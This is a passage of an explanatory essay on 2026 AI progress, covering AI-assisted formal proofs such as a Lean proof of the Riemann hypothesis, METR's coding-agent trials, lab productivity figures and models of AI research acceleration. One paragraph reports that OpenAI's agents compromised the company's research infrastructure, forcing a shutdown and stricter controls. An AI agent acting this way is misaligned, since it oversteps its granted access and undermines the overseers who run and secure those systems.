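One of the October results concerned the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A simple formula estimates how many primes are below a number x. The size of its error depends on where the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2.

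In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring slowly growing factors, this limits the error in the estimated number of primes below x to about x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, below which there are about 2 × 10^22 primes, these limits are roughly 10^21 and 10^12.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days. He planned to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a setting that resembled the simpler one. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

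Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge and Claude worked together for months, and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the view that his guidance was important. It is harder to tell whether it was indispensable, because someone would have to give the same model as much computing time without him. Even if that model failed, a slightly better one might succeed.

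Alpöge did not release a conventional paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

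Within a day, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a job no human referee could have done. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

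### Why proving was easier to hand over

Jones had expected pure mathematics to be almost entirely cognitive work. A model can go from question to proof without growing cells, recruiting patients or waiting for a disease to progress. An open problem also has a clear definition of success, while a drug may help some patients a little and harm others.

Quick checking matters just as much, because a model can then fail often and still be useful. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of its problems. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, the 722 that OpenAI posted would take about 29 years of work. A computer can check formal proofs much faster, though large ones need powerful machines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with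 96 cores.

A proof checker is a nearly perfect test of a proof, so generating many more candidate proofs is useful. Drug researchers have no comparable test. In Scannell and Bosley's model, screening more molecules helps little if the laboratory test poorly predicts what happens in patients.

However, the checker can confirm only the theorem as written, and it is easy to write down the wrong one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but other mistakes can make a theorem true and much weaker than intended. People therefore have to read the formal statement and every new definition it relies on.

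| Formal statement | New code to read for the statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None, because Mathlib already contains the statement |
| October result on the zeta function | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines |

The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions in the proof. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. So checking takes the least work for problems whose ideas experts have already put into Mathlib.

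The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including AI research. His argument is plausible for tests that are also quick. A Phase III trial is a fairly definite test, but it takes years and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a model can't learn from thousands of failed attempts. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) likewise contrasts mathematical proof with neuroscience, which depends on experiments and data.

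### What people still supplied

The problems came from mathematicians, who had often spent decades identifying them as important. Choosing questions takes research taste, and the October release gives little evidence of whether the model has it, because OpenAI supplied the list. However, AI can help rank problems. Leech and colleagues mention an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and the release contains apparent proofs for 90 of them.

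Mathematicians also have to understand the results. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, wants his colleagues to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's comment on the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true", alongside Tao's view.

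De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so 17 million lines that nobody understands would not count as one. Some people objected to the four-colour proof for a similar reason, yet mathematicians came to rely on the theorem. A verified result is useful even before anyone understands it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, so its proof made them unconditional at once. But a proof is often valuable mainly for its methods, which people can reuse only once they understand them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, is confident that people would find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in the October papers if they understood them. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he adds that the alternative is to let AI both understand the ideas and apply them.

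Attention for mathematical papers was already scarce in the 1990s, when Soviet émigrés publishing about 430 papers a year in the United States displaced some American work. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in one day. It has promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases and to fund workshops where mathematicians can study major AI results. Some mathematicians had already complained in August that its papers fell short of academic norms. One of them, Fournier-Facio, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that OpenAI should meet the same standards as everyone else.

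Translating everything into Lean would not remove this bottleneck by itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort to do so, but warn that a careless one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

### Faster results from an old technique

Mathematicians and AI systems settled famous problems much faster in 2026 than mathematicians had before. According to Yudkowsky, a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. We can't tell from a few months of results whether the speedup is a level effect, as models work through the problems within their reach, or a growth effect. If models keep improving, more problems will come within reach, but the remaining ones may be harder.

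The search for unusual elliptic curves has a numerical record, which allows a more direct comparison. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. A geometric rule turns known solutions into new ones. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions from which this rule can produce infinitely many others, and for this curve it is 1.

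Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it by three, to 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). But the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

A computer can easily check a new record, because it only has to confirm that the solutions satisfy the equation and are independent. Easy checking sped up the search here but did not lead AI to a new method. One problem over a few months is weak evidence about what AI can't do, but it does show that AI used as a tool can cause a large acceleration. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. More records cannot answer that question, since each one leaves open whether a higher one exists.

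## Coding agents inside AI laboratories, 2025 to November 2026

Much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments on computers, and a researcher can often check a program by running it. This makes the field well suited to coding agents, AI systems that write code, run it and correct their mistakes. By mid-2026, agents wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI they ran for more hours than the research staff worked. Both companies publish figures on lines of code, running time and finished tasks, but not on discoveries.

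### METR's trials

The most rigorous evidence on AI and programming comes from an older randomised trial, which METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers listed the tasks first, they could not save the easy ones for AI. They recorded how long each task took and were paid $150 an hour.

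Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when METR allowed them to use AI. Yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to a later note by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119, and they thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

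| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish a speedup. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

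A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI saves 90% of the time on three tasks but nothing on the other seven. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 73, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no effect. Time also became harder to measure because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs.

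The 2025 result no longer describes current AI systems. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the time of the first trial, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

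The finding that the developers misjudged their own speed may be less dated. But Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to the staff of AI companies today. Their estimates may therefore be more accurate, though testing this would require another trial.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Elsewhere the report uses 2024 alone as the baseline, which seems better because output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then began to rise. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

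The figure counts the lines of code that engineers add to the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of them. Since the total was eight times what engineers used to produce, the rest was at most 1.6 times their earlier output, and it included code that other programs generated.

Counting lines of code probably overstates the benefit of coding agents, whereas it understates the benefit of FORTRAN. Data from ten developers in METR's first trial suggest that AI increased the number of lines in a typical change by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

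People also ask agents to do work they would never have done themselves. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company did not save four years of an engineer's salary. Similarly, no chipmaker saved the $900 million that its design would have cost with 1990 methods.

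Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research work done by a given staff. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, research output depends equally on code and on all other work, and

labour uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa then varied how strongly a shortage of other work limits the value of extra code. Jones's bottleneck parameter measures the same thing, so the table uses Jones's scale. Kwa assumed throughout that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

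| Bottleneck parameter | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Jones's preferred value) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0 (the simplest version) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift in total research is about the same whether researchers produced eight times as much code by coding extremely fast for a small part of the day or moderately fast for most of it. Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would at most have doubled their code, because they could at most double the time they spent on everything else.

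Both arguments hold only if the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. When Kwa assumed that AI makes code 1.83 times as long and speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate of the uplift fell to between 1.84 and 2.08. The estimate also depends on the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose one half because most people he asked found it reasonable, but at 30% the formula would give only 1.9. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

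An uplift of 2.5 would still not mean 2.5 times as many discoveries, because some of the extra work may duplicate other work and many ideas have to wait for experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test them.

Epoch AI, a research group outside the laboratories, looked for similar gains in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, which nobody could do unaided. Estimating effort should be more reliable than counting lines, but the models may misjudge it, and they estimate the work in a change rather than its value. Codex is also a product, so its code is weak evidence about the research that goes into new models.

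### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's study, they produced about 2.7 times as much, but there is no reason to expect the same error.

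METR had other objections to an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

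The March poll was a separate survey, so not all of these criticisms apply to it. But asking more people reduces only random error, so if most people misjudge their speed in the same direction, as METR's developers did, even a survey of thousands would be wrong.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an OpenAI survey of its staff in which the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the labour uplift is 10/6, or about 1.7.

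That is less than half of what Anthropic's staff reported. The companies and their models differ, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. It is easy to say "four times", but a respondent who is asked about giving up colleagues has to think about what each of them does. That question may also make people too cautious, since few would happily trade away their team. Both surveys suggest that AI helps a good deal, but neither measures the gain precisely.

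### Agent workdays and finished tasks

OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this may sound like three additional researchers for each person.

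An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake counts for as much as one that solves an important problem. The figure could also be too low, since an agent can sometimes do in an hour what would take a person all day. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its computing systems.

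By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These amounts measure research inputs, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count them as extra staff even if the agents had achieved nothing.

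OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks come closer to measuring useful work. They give the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models are one likely reason for the rise. But OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed too, and that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents always finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the easy share of delegated tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate goes from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The figures could instead understate the improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more complex work.

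A rough calculation shows how much time the change could save. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and delegating it takes half an hour for instructions and checking. If the researcher has to redo every failed task, the average time is 2.8 hours at a 23% success rate and 2.1 hours at 46%, which is about 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. The real saving may be larger, because a researcher can often fix a failed attempt with a correction, but it would be smaller if checking took longer.

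The success rate counts the tasks an agent finishes, so even a perfect rate could include experiments that were carried out faithfully but were not worth running, and it would not measure how many discoveries were made.

In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows people to help. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The milestone therefore shows that agents can do such work with supervision, but not that researchers can rely on them to do it alone. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

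Success also varies by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model to produce answers. A training run can occupy expensive computers for weeks, so catching a fault early saves money and compute for experiments. But catching faults does not produce a new idea for the next run, and people still have to write most of the difficult inference code.

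The failures with inference code are surprising because models do well on a smaller version of such work. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The two companies' results come from different models and tasks. Anthropic's test is self-contained and has a fixed measure of success, while code in daily use has to work with many other programs.

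### What the staff still do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a system. Planning's small share of the output is limited evidence that agents did little of it, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program, but it is consistent with what the staff describe.

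The agents have also changed how colleagues help one another. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, apparently not because people had switched to another channel. At Anthropic, one employee had not written any code for about five months, and another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other. These changes free specialists for other work, much as FORTRAN freed the programmers at General Motors.

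Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, and human review has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Claude also reviews every proposed change. After testing this automated review on past code, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. This helps with the bottleneck, but people or other tests would still have to find the remaining bugs.

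The agents created a security problem at OpenAI too. On 20 July the company discovered that they had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and researchers had to adapt their work to stricter controls. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Counts of agent workdays and lines of code do not subtract the human work that such an incident causes.

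Anthropic has also tested how much of a whole research project Claude can do. In one experiment, Claude agents had to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

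Choosing the next step in an investigation is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at finding a better direction when a researcher has gone off course, but the test does not show that they choose better than researchers overall.

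*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) and The Rundown AI report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The 26% figure weights each task by the time people would need to do it, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had made that 26% instantaneous and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. However, Claude also helps with the rest. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving used benchmark scores rather than this measure.

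Who comes up with the ideas bears more directly on the question of discoveries. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on the model GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the researchers' own accounts of a few selected ideas, and "helped generate" does not specify how much they contributed themselves. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

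## How much AI research accelerated in 2026, and why

Lines of code and agent workdays measure how much work AI laboratories do, but not how quickly their models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many AI tests into one score. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. In 2026, METR used the AECI to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

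### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment from Anthropic and did not try the unreleased models. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

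Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Rate of improvement since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
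|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. If a model already answers 90% of the questions on a test, the rest may be slightly harder or much harder, so the same rise in its score can represent a small improvement or a large one. Alternative assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

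METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a return to normal.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

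Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a public report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

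*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

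### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She begins by treating a model's capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the compute doubles software efficiency. Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If software supplied a share s of earlier growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve

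(1 + s) / s

times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times as fast if software supplied half of earlier growth, and 2.5 times if it supplied two thirds. Cotra arrives at the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

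rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute on its old path, doubling software progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose that before AI helped, Anthropic doubled both its research staff and its experiment compute every year, which was just enough to keep software progress steady. To make progress twice as fast from then on, AI would need to provide a labour uplift of 4 at the start, 8 after six months and 16 after a year. Cotra doesn't give such a calculation, but she estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress is perhaps 10, though she is very uncertain.

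She finds this surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on Slack, answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People's speed can also rise much more than the value of what they produce. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. If the same ratio applies to Anthropic's staff, working 12 times faster would make their work about 6 to 8 times more valuable.

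Each step of the argument also magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for other starting figures that METR considers possible, assuming that software accounted for half of earlier growth.

| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
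| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 |

It is also uncertain how much AI progress comes from software and how much from training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also says that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that have a larger effect when training compute is higher. In that case, the two growth rates can't simply be added together, and larger training runs could produce part of the gain attributed to better software.

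### Whether hiring could have done the same

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines the same idea more exactly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if it would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, without tiring.

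Ten times as many people would achieve less than this, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Cotra concludes that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

In the idea production function, λ accounts for losses from duplicated work. Matching a tenfold serial uplift takes about 22 times as many people if λ is 0.75, the value used earlier, and 100 times as many if it is 0.5. Under this formula, adding enough people can always match the uplift, so Cotra's stronger claim requires a firm limit, such as work that must be done in sequence or a shortage of people able to do it. Both are plausible in a field that depends on a small number of specialists.

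However, her claim is about the tenfold uplift, which nobody has measured. If the true uplift is 2.5, a λ of 0.75 means that Anthropic could have matched it with about 3.4 times as many researchers, which would have been difficult but not impossible. The researcher who credited hiring may therefore be partly right. Cotra assumes that the human staff kept growing at about its old rate, and although METR saw data on staff numbers, its published figures don't separate out the effect of hiring.

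### Smaller estimates of the labour uplift

Thomas Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, a labour uplift of about 2.5 in the spring of 2026, is only a quarter of Cotra's. To compare them, one has to convert labour uplift into progress. In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses,

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

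This is almost the same as Cotra's square root, with slightly more weight on labour. The table applies it with no extra experiment compute.

| Basis of the estimate | Labour uplift | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5 | 1.7 times as fast |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March | 4 | 2.1 times |
| Cotra, from METR's assessment | 10 | 3.5 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 12 | 3.9 times |

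If software supplied half of earlier progress, the uplift Kwa estimated would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is consistent with the low end of METR's range but not with a doubling. His estimate covers only coding, though, and Anthropic has released better models since the spring.

When Anthropic reported its March survey, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company's AI was providing a fourfold serial acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up requires a labour uplift of 1.3 to 1.6 if compute is unchanged. METR's assessment suggests that he was too cautious, unless something other than labour contributed a large part of the acceleration.

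A small randomised trial provides evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

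Giving everyone the same task avoids the main problem of METR's earlier trials, in which developers could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But the trial compares two AI models, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The participants also had a single number to improve, the program's running time. Coding agents are best suited to this kind of task, so the 1.8-fold gain probably overstates the difference between the models for research as a whole.

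### The role of experiment compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before, but Karthik Tadepalli argues that it probably did grow faster. If AI lets researchers propose and code twice as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them twice as much compute. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

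Greenblatt's formula shows how much difference this makes.

| Labour | Experiment compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.46 times as fast |
| unchanged | 2 times | 1.37 times |
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Doubling progress with fixed compute takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. If compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough, because the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1. Likewise, the 2.5- to 3-fold software progress that Cotra derives would need only 2.5 to 3 times the labour if compute rose in proportion. Kwa's estimate would then be compatible with METR's doubling.

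When labour and compute rise by the same factor, their exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks this figure includes the effect of the extra compute, in which case AI itself would account for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute used for experiments could still have grown faster.

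The evidence on how much compute Anthropic added is weak. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes spending on serving customers and training models. Steady fourfold growth also wouldn't explain an acceleration, because it was already part of the old trend. If experiment compute used to grow fourfold a year, it would have had to grow eightfold in the past year to reach twice its expected level.

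Increasing compute in proportion to labour is also best only if additional compute costs no more than the compute a company already has. Chips are expensive and hard to get quickly, and if Anthropic didn't buy more, it would have to take them from customers or from training. If labour doubled but experiment compute rose only 24% above its trend, AI would account for about 80% of their combined effect instead of 55%. Tadepalli's argument shows that AI's share could be under half, but the public data do not show that it is.

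How much of the gain to credit to AI also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI was the underlying cause of the whole gain, since neither increase would have happened without it. But if a government limited experiment compute, the same labour uplift would produce much less progress, because doubling labour alone speeds up software progress by only 46%. Tadepalli is interested in the effect of such a limit, and he sees his result as a reason to favour rules that restrict the compute used for research.

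The dispute also matters for hiring. If extra compute contributed nearly half of the gain, the rest required a small enough increase in labour that a large hiring campaign, with the same compute, might have come close to matching the full gain.

### Google DeepMind's different result

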